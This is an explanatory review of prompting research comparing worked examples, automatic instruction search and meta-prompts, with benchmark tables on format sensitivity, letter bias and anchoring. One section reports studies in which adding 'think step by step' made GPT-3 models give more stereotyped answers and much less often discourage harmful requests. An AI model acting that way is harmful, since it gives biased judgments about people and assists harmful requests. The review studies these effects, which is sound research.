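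Studies from autumn 2026 found a less consistent advantage for instructions. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared GEPA with MIPROv2 on five benchmarks, including HotpotQA, IFBench and BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The table shows average scores in per cent.

| Model | Original prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning mode off | 41.4 | 40.9 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.4 | 22.6 | 21.3 |

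GEPA won with Qwen but lost with the older Llama model. Each model had to both rewrite and follow its own instructions, so a weaker model was at a disadvantage in both steps. This fits the explanation that instruction search needs a capable model.

Most of GEPA's lead on Qwen came from IFBench, where it scored 40.4% to MIPROv2's 31.3%. On the other four benchmarks, its lead averaged only 0.4 points. IFBench tests requirements that don't appear in the training questions, so solved examples may lead the model to satisfy the wrong requirements. Examples also lowered MIPROv2's IFBench score in the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues. Instructions may therefore have the clearest advantage over examples when the prompt is used on questions that differ from those available for the search.

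Yi and colleagues found that no method was consistently best at labelling stress and emotions. On stress, GEPA had the best macro-F1 and accuracy with Qwen3-8B. With the larger Qwen3-32B, a version of GEPA that also merges prompts had the best macro-F1, but a prompt with unoptimised examples had the best accuracy, at 68.5%. On a task with 28 possible emotions, MIPROv2 was best on both measures with Qwen3-8B.

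In their records, instruction search sometimes produced prompts that contradicted themselves or gave emotions the wrong label numbers. One prompt had only three of 28 numbers correct. Validation scores exposed the worst errors but didn't reliably identify the best prompt. Among three prompts that GEPA selected for stress, the one with the highest development score (85.0) had the lowest test score (76.0), and the one with the lowest development score (79.0) had the highest test score (80.0).

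These results may not apply to reasoning models, which may already do what an optimised instruction would make them do. Giummarra and colleagues tested GEPA on two reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, with Claude Opus 4.8 rewriting the prompts. They used 250 competition problems from MATH, scored by the percentage of correct answers, and 500 questions from HotpotQA, scored by how closely the words of each answer match the reference.

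| Test and model | One-line prompt | GEPA | Prompt written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | 90.8 | 87.2 |
| MATH, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.8 |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.5 | 80.9 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2 | 82.2 | 79.7 |

GEPA helped both models on MATH but neither on HotpotQA. With Qwen on HotpotQA, it tried other prompts and then returned the original unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues found large gains from GEPA on HotpotQA, but their system had to search Wikipedia in several steps, which leaves more for an instruction to explain. Giummarra and colleagues gave the models all the relevant paragraphs, along with some irrelevant ones.

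The gains on MATH don't necessarily reflect better mathematical reasoning. Giummarra and colleagues checked every problem on which GEPA's prompt changed DeepSeek's result. Eighteen results went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. In 12 of the 18, the model with the old prompt had used up its limit of 4,096 tokens without giving an answer. In the other six, its answer had been equivalent to the right one but in a form that the scoring program rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. They found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty reasoning. The prompt helped mainly by telling the model to write only the final answer and in what form.

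They didn't publish the same check for Qwen. Its gain remained when they excluded failed requests, but unfinished answers could still explain it, because DeepSeek's unfinished answers had counted as successful requests. The longer prompt also increased Qwen's total token use on MATH by 63%, although the answers arrived about 30% sooner.

Giummarra and colleagues didn't test a prompt with solved examples. A single short solution with its answer in the expected format might have fixed many of the same failures, or its reasoning might have interfered with a good method the model already had.

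## Do examples help or harm models that already reason well?

Examples with written-out reasoning greatly helped the large models of 2022, which seldom showed their steps unless prompted to. Many later models show their steps by default, so it isn't obvious what such examples still add.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Xiang Cheng, Chengyan Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with and without examples on the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH. The models were instruction-tuned, mainly from the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and the Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion). Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command. The zero-shot prompt was therefore much like Kojima and colleagues' "step by step" prompt, with a fixed answer format.

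### A scoring error that favoured examples

A marking error at first made the models seem to do better on GSM8K with examples than without. OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, two open-source toolkits for testing models, took the last number in a response as the answer. If a model solved the pens problem, wrote a boxed 8 and added "for all 12 pens", the program would take 12 as the answer and mark the response wrong. In a real case from GSM8K, the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the program extracted 12. Examples reduced such errors because each ended with "So the answer is" and a number, and the models tended to finish the same way.

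Xiang Cheng and colleagues changed the program to take the number in the box, and the zero-shot scores rose above those of every few-shot prompt in the comparison. The comparison was lopsided because they had corrected only the zero-shot scores, but they applied the correction to every prompt in their later experiments.

They also replaced parts of the examples with "xxx" to see which parts had helped under the old marking. Accuracy fell when they masked the questions, and fell further when they masked the solutions too. Examples that contained only the closing phrase were better than none, but completely masked examples were not. So most of the apparent benefit came from showing the model how to end its response. Min and colleagues similarly found that examples help classification largely by showing the layout and the allowed answers.

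### Better examples, and more of them

With the marking corrected, Xiang Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing eight examples from each benchmark's training questions. These included choosing at random and choosing for similarity to the test question, for solutions with many steps, or for variety. Most models did about the same as with no examples, or worse.

Changing the number of examples didn't help much either. On GSM8K, four or six examples with many steps beat the zero-shot prompt by about 0.2 percentage points, which is two or three questions. On MATH, nearly every few-shot prompt did worse than the zero-shot one.

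GSM8K leaves little room for improvement. With no examples, Qwen2.5-7B scored 90.6% and Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.4% in *EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). But Qwen2.5-7B scored only 75.0% on 500 problems from MATH, so limited room for improvement can't explain why examples failed to help there.

The ordinary examples may have been too simple for these models. To test this, Xiang Cheng and colleagues replaced the solutions with ones from two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. These generally worked better than the ordinary examples, and six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max raised Qwen2.5-72B above its zero-shot score on MATH. In most cases, though, the zero-shot prompt did as well or better. R1's solutions include frequent self-checks, but the Qwen2.5 models didn't start checking their own work when given these solutions as examples.

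Examples did significantly improve the accuracy of three weaker models, Llama-3.2-1B and the older Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B. Their answers were already being marked correctly, so the gain probably came from better reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without examples, although it is less than a quarter of the size of Llama-2-7B, so training seems to matter more here than size.

But weaker models don't always benefit more. *GRAD* (2025) used a model trained to write examples for each question. The examples helped Qwen2.5-14B on datasets similar to the example-writing model's training data. On less similar datasets, smaller models did better with no examples.

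### Do strong models ignore their examples?

Xiang Cheng and colleagues then damaged the examples by replacing half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. In most cases, the damage did not lower the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models much. They concluded that strong models largely ignore examples and rely on the instruction.

They supported this by showing that the examples had low attention weights, which measure how strongly the network draws on each earlier token as it writes. This evidence is weaker because their main illustration covers a single question and one small part of the network, and text with a low weight can still affect the answer. Huang and colleagues tested milder damage, such as missing or repeated steps and altered numbers, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy with ordinary chains of thought also fell very little.

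But "ignore" is too strong, because a model that ignored the examples would make the same mistakes with or without them. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B got 183 questions wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 questions were wrong both times. The examples fixed 92 errors and caused 91 new ones, changing the result on about 14% of the test. Random sampling can't explain this, because the model always wrote its most probable token. Any change to the prompt, even nonsense, might have a similar effect, so these figures don't prove that the model used the content of the examples.

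### Long solutions for reasoning models

Reasoning models write much longer chains of thought, and their developers had doubts about examples from the start. *From Harm to Help* (Haonan Wang, Weida Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek evaluated R1 without examples because it was concerned that the model was sensitive to its prompt and that standard few-shot prompts might lower its scores. One possible reason for lower scores is that people wrote the standard examples for weaker models, so the examples contain worse reasoning than a reasoning model would produce by itself.

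Haonan Wang and colleagues tested this explanation with high-quality examples. For each test question, they searched a collection of 114,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and used the solutions to the most similar questions as examples. They tested three Qwen3 models and two "distilled" models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. Accuracy fell for every model on both benchmarks, and fell further with more examples.

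| Benchmark | Fall with one example | Fall with three examples | Average reasoning in one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | about 6–16% | up to 35% | 6,142 tokens |
| GPQA | 1–5% | 4–8% | 2,994 tokens |

The distilled models had learned from the same kind of text, so an unfamiliar style can't explain their losses.

To separate the possible causes, let x be the question, D the examples, r the model's reasoning and y its answer. Then

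p(r, y | x, D) = p(r | x, D) × p(y | x, r, D)

Examples can lead a model to reason badly or to draw the wrong answer from good reasoning. Haonan Wang and colleagues tested the second possibility by removing the example after the model had finished reasoning but before it wrote the answer. Accuracy rose slightly but was still lower than with no example at all, so most of the damage seems to happen during the reasoning.

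They identified two kinds of failure from individual responses. In one, the model copies from a problem that only looks similar. In their main case, the example used the digits 1 to 8 to make two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each summed to around 18. The test question also used the digits 1 to 8, but asked about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model carried over the two groups and wrote that the digits in the odd positions and those in the even positions must each add up to 18.

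The number is right, although Haonan Wang and colleagues present it as a mistake. A number is divisible by 11 if the sums of its digits in odd and even positions differ by a multiple of 11. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36, so the difference must be even, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, and four different digits from this set add up to at least 10. Both sums are therefore 18. The model left out this reasoning and the requirement that the last digit be even. Without that requirement, there are 4,608 such numbers instead of 2,304. The case is good evidence of copying, but since the copied number was correct, it could only have done harm by distracting the model from the rest of the problem.

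The other failure is that the model does not apply a useful strategy from the example. In one example, certain people could not be neighbours, and the solution listed every forbidden pair. The test question concerned 16 chairs in a row, where nobody could sit directly between two other people. Listing the forbidden groups of three would have worked, but the model copied the rule about pairs and assumed that no two people could sit next to each other. For eight people, this leaves 9 ways to choose the chairs, while the actual rule allows 2,907.

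### Turning an example into a strategy

To keep the useful part of an example, Haonan Wang and colleagues developed Insight-to-Solve. It has three steps:

1. The model compares the example's question with the new one and lists the similarities and differences, without solving anything.
2. It reads the example's solution together with this comparison, and writes down only the techniques likely to work on the new question.
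3. It solves the new question using the comparison and the techniques. The prompt still includes the example's question, but no longer its solution.

The instructions are the same for every problem, so they act as a meta-prompt applied to an example. In a longer version, the model then revises its solution up to three times.

The largest reported gain was for GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 34% to 48%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points on AIME and 1.7 on GPQA. On three smaller models, the method was also compared with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote of 3 or 32 attempts. The table shows percentage accuracy.

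| Test and model | No example | Vote of 3 | Insight-to-Solve | Vote of 32 | With revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, distilled 7B | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| AIME, distilled 14B | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |
| GPQA, distilled 7B | 51.3 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 55.2 |
| GPQA, distilled 14B | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 63.0 |
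| GPQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.0 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

Insight-to-Solve without revision makes as many calls containing the test question as a vote over three answers. It beat that vote by 1.3 to 2.7 points on AIME, or two to four answers out of 150 (30 problems, five times each), and by 0.1 to 0.2 points on GPQA. A vote over 32 answers beat the version with revision on AIME for all three models. The scores with revision are also slightly inflated, because each comes from whichever of the three rounds scored best on the test itself.

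The method clearly avoids the harm that a plain example causes, but the example may not contribute anything, since much of the gain over a single attempt may come from extra computation. Settling this would require running the same steps with no example, asking the model only to analyse the question and list useful techniques.

### Why did examples do harm in one study and not the other?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether strong models pay attention to examples, but they differed in almost every respect.

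| | Xiang Cheng and colleagues | Haonan Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning models |
| Benchmarks | GSM8K and MATH | AIME 2025 and GPQA |
| Examples | Mostly eight short solutions | One to three long solutions |
| Choice of examples | Seven methods, including random | Most similar question |
| Effect on accuracy | None or a small loss | Clear losses that grew with each example |

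Example length is one likely reason the results differ. The losses were larger on AIME, where the examples were about twice as long as on GPQA. Haonan Wang and colleagues allowed at most 32,000 tokens for the prompt and response together. The reasoning in three AIME examples took up more than 18,000 of these on average, which left less than half for the new problem and its solution. Some responses may have run out of space, as DeepSeek's did in the experiment by Giummarra and colleagues. A lack of space can't easily explain the losses from one example, which usually left plenty of room.

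R1's solutions didn't have the same effect on the Qwen2.5 models, so reasoning in R1's style isn't harmful in itself. But R1 writes far less about a jigsaw puzzle than about a competition problem, so the Qwen2.5 test doesn't rule out length as a cause.

Difficulty probably matters too, because a misleading example is unlikely to stop a model from solving a problem it can already solve reliably. Examples made little difference on GSM8K, usually lowered accuracy on the harder MATH, and lowered it most on AIME. Accuracy fell less on GPQA than on AIME, even though GPQA's questions are also very hard, but the GPQA examples were shorter and a model can score 25% by guessing.

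Neither study separates these causes. Haonan Wang and colleagues compared long examples only with a prompt that had no examples. They could have also tested their examples with the words shuffled, as in the other study. If accuracy had then recovered, the cause would have been the examples' content; otherwise, it would have been their length.

Other experiments show that strong models don't always ignore examples. When black squares marked the right answers in the examples, DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models changed many of their answers, and incorrect draft solutions to the same problem lowered GPT-5's accuracy on AIME. Models seem to follow examples that offer a shortcut or closely resemble the problem, but they have nothing to learn from eight short solutions that contain only arithmetic they already know.

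### Where examples still help

A competition problem states everything the solver needs to know. Many practical tasks don't, and there examples can still make a large difference.

*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) tested whether language models could predict disease from patients' medical histories. It used ROC-AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the disease than to a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The average ROC-AUC was 0.552 with a plain zero-shot prompt, 0.563 with a request for reasoning and 0.648 with worked examples.

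The examples also changed what the models wrote. Qwen3-8B's reasoning mentioned signs of neurological disease or delirium in 80% of cases with examples and 13% without. Without examples, its risk scores never exceeded 0.35, so it predicted no positive cases at a threshold of 0.5. With them, scores reached 0.85 and it correctly identified three positive cases. The examples evidently helped show the model how to use the scale. But ROC-AUC also rose, and it depends only on how the patients rank, so the ranking must have improved too. The final ROC-AUC is still low for a medical test.

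Frontier models can also learn from examples when they have little or no chance to reason in writing. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to track a network of points named after fruit and name the fruit two steps to the right. The models included GPT-6.1-Terra and Gemini-3.8-Flash, with reasoning off or set low and replies limited to 16 tokens. Accuracy rose substantially with more examples, and GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 examples.

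Examples might have helped only by ruling out some of the possible answers. The experiment tested this by shuffling the final question's walk through the graph, which removed the information needed to answer it. The models did clearly worse, so they had been using that information. This doesn't prove that examples would still help if the models could reason at length.

Examples also help when a model has to follow an unusual procedure. Skeleton-of-thought prompting has a model write a short outline and then expand each point. Without examples, Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.2% with this method on the 500 MATH problems, compared with 75.0% for an ordinary chain of thought. Huang and colleagues found that skeleton-of-thought accuracy rose as they added up to 12 examples and came close to that of chain of thought. On CommonsenseQA, it overtook chain of thought with four or more examples.

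*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) helps explain why reasoning models need examples less. It calculates how many examples would help an ideal Bayesian predictor as much as a task description does. Every language model it tested made far less use of a very specific description than that predictor would when answering without reasoning, but most came close to it when they reasoned. A model that can make full use of a description has less need for examples that convey the same information.

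But the instruction may be wrong. If there is a fixed chance that a description doesn't apply to the task, its value is limited however precise it is. Suppose that one description in ten belongs to a different task. The model can't detect the mismatch from a more detailed description, but it can from an example that contradicts the description. Under these conditions, the three models tested with reasoning relied less on descriptions that the examples contradicted. Examples can therefore help a model detect a wrong instruction, even when they add nothing to a correct one.

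### What OpenAI advises

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, the guide to a model family that preceded GPT-6, recommends shorter prompts. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15% and used 41–66% fewer tokens. These prompts had fewer repeated instructions and examples, but also simpler tool descriptions, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from removing examples.

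The guide still recommends keeping examples that express a product requirement or correct a weakness the developer has measured. For instance, a company might need every report in a particular layout, which a model couldn't work out by reasoning alone. OpenAI's *Prompting*, a more general guide, suggests grouping examples in a compact block so that they are easy to read and update.

General instructions may also be unnecessary. Haonan Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its reasoning models. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested "Think step by step" on 198 GPQA questions, asking each one 25 times. Compared with a request for a direct answer, the instruction raised average scores by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, but lowered them by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Responses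 with the instruction took 20–80% longer. More specific instructions can still help reasoning models, as GEPA's did on MATH when they specified the form of the answer.

OpenAI suggests starting with a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and repeating the same tests after each change to see which parts are worth keeping.

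## What biases remain when a prompt has no examples?

A prompt without examples gives the model no example labels or solutions to copy. But removing examples does not make an evaluation unbiased, as Zhang and colleagues concede in their revised paper. Some remaining biases come from training, such as GPT-3's preference for common words. Others come from the prompt itself, including its layout, instructions, the letters beside the options and any stray numbers.

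### Spaces, colons and capitals

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much accuracy depends on layout alone. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they kept the wording and the examples fixed and changed only separators, spaces, capital letters and the way items were numbered. If aᵢ is the accuracy with layout i, then

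spread = max(aᵢ) − min(aᵢ)

With ten random layouts per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for Llama-2-13B. On a task that involved sorting passages into four types of stereotype, accuracy was 4.3% with a colon after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% with a space instead. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the colons must have made the model systematically favour wrong labels.

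Adding examples did not remove this sensitivity. When Sclar and colleagues tried 320 layouts on Llama-2-70B, scores on a quarter of the tasks varied by at least 29.2 points across layouts with one example and at least 31.0 with five. These figures don't show whether going from no examples to one reduces the sensitivity.

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared prompts containing one example with prompts containing none. They hid different combinations of words in a question to measure how much each group of words contributed to the model's answer. Then they made small changes to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", and measured how much the contributions changed. A single example made the contributions considerably more stable, and further examples helped less. But the contributions often changed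 even when the answer didn't, so this is only indirect evidence about accuracy.

Using examples also requires choosing how to lay them out. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) varied only the character that separates one example from the next and found large changes in accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Do newer models still react to format?

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no examples in the prompt. It applied four groups of changes that preserve a question's meaning. The table shows how many percentage points scores fell under the most damaging change in each group, averaged over the benchmarks.

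| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words, extra spaces and similar | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or blank lines at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrased question | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so a typical change would cause a smaller loss. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look less robust than it can be. But chain-of-thought reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only a little. Its average loss from typos, missing small words or extra spaces was 2.8 points without it and 2.4 with it.

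Examples again had mixed effects. Padding the ends of the prompt was especially harmful when the prompt contained examples, but the ranking of the open-weight models was generally more stable with examples than without.

Later models show signs of improvement. *CombEval* (2026) posed each of its counting problems in two equivalent wordings. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash solved some problems in only one wording, while the strongest recent models were more consistent.

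Without examples, small models can still be very sensitive to where the instruction appears in the prompt. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) moved the instruction away from the sentence that the model had to classify, which lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points for all five of their main models on both single-sentence tests. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.7% to 27.6% at sorting news into four topics, where guessing would score about 25%. The 74.7% is an average over three prompts, one of which contained examples, but this can't explain the fall, because even if that prompt had scored 100%, the other two would have averaged 62%. On two reasoning benchmarks, moving the instruction made little difference.

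Some of the apparent sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates each. The usual way to score open models on multiple-choice tests is to take the most probable option as the answer. Scored this way, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when another language model judged Gemma-2's written answers. Sclar and colleagues also mostly ranked probabilities, so their largest spreads may exaggerate how much the models' written answers would have changed.

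But individual answers can change even when the average stays stable. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. On 73% of the questions, the 12 templates led to answers that were all correct or all incorrect. On the other 27%, some templates led to correct answers and others to incorrect ones, and many of these differences must have cancelled out in the average.

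### A preference for certain letters

Language models can show a bias on multiple-choice questions even when the prompt has no examples. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used prompts without examples and moved the right answer to the same position in every MMLU question.

| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
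|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Llama-30B favoured A and GPT-3.5 favoured C. To find out whether the letter or the position mattered, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that B might label the third option. For GPT-3.5, this hardly reduced the imbalance. Then they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 5.5 points to 1.0, so most of GPT-3.5's bias came from the letters. In some other models, position mattered as well. Telling GPT-3.5 to consider the options without bias didn't help, and asking it to think step by step helped little.

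To separate this preference from knowledge of the answer, Zheng and colleagues treat the model's probability as a product. Let d be a letter and o the option beside it. Then

P(d) ∝ (preference for letter d) × (belief in option o)

Rotating the options pairs each option with each letter once. The model's log belief in the option beside a letter, averaged over all the rotations, is therefore the same for every letter. Any remaining difference between the letters is due to the model's preference for some letters over others.

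Suppose a model has to say which is heavier, (A) a litre of oil or (B) a litre of water, and gives A a probability of 60%. With the options swapped, it gives A 86%. It chooses A both times, but its probabilities still contain some knowledge, because the odds on A rise from 1.5 to about 6 when A is water. The geometric mean of the two odds, √(1.5 × 6) = 3, is the preference for the letter A. Removing that preference leaves odds of √(6 ÷ 1.5) = 2 in favour of water, so water gets twice the probability of oil. Zheng and colleagues estimated the letter preference from a small share of the questions, for example 5%, and used it to correct the rest without needing any right answers.

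Five examples often reduced the bias but could also change its direction. Llama-30B chose C too rarely without examples and too often with them. Reif and Schwartz found less label bias with eight examples than with none. They also measured how far a model's average probabilities were from an even split. This distance was as high as 0.25 without examples, which for two labels means 75% to 25%, and about 0.05 in the best case with examples.

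All these models date from 2024 or earlier. In Young's 2026 test, moving a wrong option to position A changed hardly any answers. This suggests that the bias is much weaker in models that reason at length, although the test covered only one position.

### Step-by-step reasoning about people

Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improves arithmetic, but it can make other answers worse. Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, tested it on three stereotype benchmarks and on 200 requests for help with something harmful. The stereotype questions didn't contain enough information to answer, so the right choice was always a version of "unknown". In one, a Mormon man and a Hindu man talk about their families, and the model must choose which has more than one wife. Prompted to think step by step, a model wrote that Mormonism allows polygamy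 and chose the Mormon.

Across three GPT-3 models, the sentence lowered the share of "unknown" answers by an average of 8.8 points and the share of responses that discouraged the harmful behaviour by an average of 19.4 points. Both effects varied widely between models.

| Model | Change in "unknown" answers | Discouraging responses, plain prompt | Discouraging responses, "step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
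| text-davinci-001 | −11 points | 19% | 18% |
| text-davinci-002 | −17.5 points | 19% | 15% |
| text-davinci-003 | +2 points | 78% | 25% |

The newest model no longer gave more stereotyped answers on average, although it still did in a third of the settings. But it accounted for almost all of the rise in harmful responses. OpenAI had trained it to discourage harmful requests, and adding one general sentence to the prompt reversed most of that improvement.

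Small differences in format also mattered here. On one stereotype benchmark, "step by step" raised text-davinci-001's score by 3.6 points with one template and lowered it by 28.7 with another. Explicitly instructing the model to treat people equally and choose "unknown" when information was missing nearly eliminated the drop for text-davinci-003. With the same instruction, "step by step" still lowered text-davinci-002's score by 11.8 points.

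This experiment doesn't show that examples would be safer. Shaikh and colleagues left them out partly because a model could learn from them to repeat the neutral answer, and so score well because of majority-label bias. The experiment also doesn't show how current models behave, because text-davinci-003 is from 2022. Many newer models reason without being told to, so adding the sentence may change less than it did then.

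### Irrelevant numbers

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards an unrelated number. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) used 100 estimation questions, each preceded by a sentence about a slot machine showing a number. In the control prompt, a string of Xs replaced the number. The models chose among nine values, and averaging over 20 orders of the options reduced any effect of their letters or positions.

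All four models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, shifted their answers towards the irrelevant number. In one question, the right answer was 27 days and the options ran from 15 to 49. On a range that wide, the average shifts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would be about five days down after a low number and seven days up after a high one. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they would be about two days down and one day up. The irrelevant number was always one of the options, so part of the effect may be the models repeating a number from the prompt.

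Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, report anchoring rates of 38% to 51% for six models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. They also argue that anchoring is unavoidable in any model that reads from left to right. Their proof is unconvincing because it shows only that a signal from the anchor number reaches the part of the network that produces the answer, and later steps could still cancel that signal.

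Removing examples from a prompt also removes their numbers, but the question or instructions can still contain other numbers. Neither study put the irrelevant number in a solved example, so we don't know whether examples anchor a model more strongly than other text.

### How a meta-prompt could steer the answer

A meta-prompt can bias answers in ways similar to examples. If its first step is to name the type of problem, a wrong name may lead the model to a wrong method, as a misleading example would. If the model has to list the evidence for a claim before the evidence against it, it may be more likely to accept the claim. A model given the role of "strict safety inspector" will probably report more faults than one given the role of "helpful assistant", even with the same records. Instructions found by automatic search may even contain copied examples.

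The evidence for such effects is mostly indirect. Kojima and colleagues showed that the wording of a single sentence can greatly change accuracy, but not that it favours particular answers. In the *Brittlebench* results, the group of changes that includes personas lowered GPT-5's score by up to 4.8 points on average, but this doesn't show which answers the personas favoured.

Two of the three stereotype benchmarks asked "Which of these is more accurate?", which implies that one of the statements is, although the right answer was "unknown". Adding "step by step" lowered text-davinci-002's score by 24.1 and 22.2 points on these two, and by 6.3 points on the third, which had its own questions. The wording may also have contributed to the larger drops, but the model's answers on the third benchmark were already more biased without "step by step", so its score had less room to fall. A direct test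 would change one step or persona in a meta-prompt and count how often the model gives each answer.

### What would a fair comparison look like?

A fair comparison of examples and meta-prompts would use the same model, questions and scorer. It would also try several wordings of each kind of prompt, because one wording may happen to suit the model. The wording that works best on one model may not be the best for another. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the best template was the same for different models on only about 30% of datasets.

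The few-shot prompts would also need several sets of examples, each in several orders. With five wordings, five sets and four orders, there are 100 few-shot prompts but only five meta-prompts. Comparing the best of each would favour the few-shot prompts, because the highest of 100 scores is more likely to be high by luck than the highest of five. The gap between the best and worst scores also tends to grow with the number of prompts. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 layouts to 20 would widen the gap by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. A fairer comparison would test equal numbers of prompts, report the average and standard deviation for each kind, and use separate questions to choose a winner.

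The scorer has to recognise a right answer in any form. Karmakar and Chatterjee's scoring program at first looked for the answer's letter at the start of the response or of its last line. When the prompt asked for reasoning, accuracy on science questions appeared to fall from 71–90% to 10–20%, but most of that drop disappeared with a better scorer. For multiple-choice questions, the right answer should appear equally often beside each letter, and accuracy should be reported for each letter as well as overall.

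Even the standard deviation can miss instability. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Romanou and colleagues split its variance into two parts:

Var(Y) = (variance between questions) + (average variance between prompts on the same question)

Suppose ten prompts each score 80%. The model might get the same questions right with every prompt, in which case all the variance is between questions. Or it might get each question wrong with two of the ten prompts, a different two for different questions, in which case all the variance is between prompts. The prompts' scores have the same average and standard deviation in both cases, but the wording affects which answers are right only in the second. In *Brittlebench*, differences between prompts made up more than a quarter of the variance for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. Romanou and colleagues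 ran each prompt only once, so these shares include some randomness, which could be measured by repeating each prompt.
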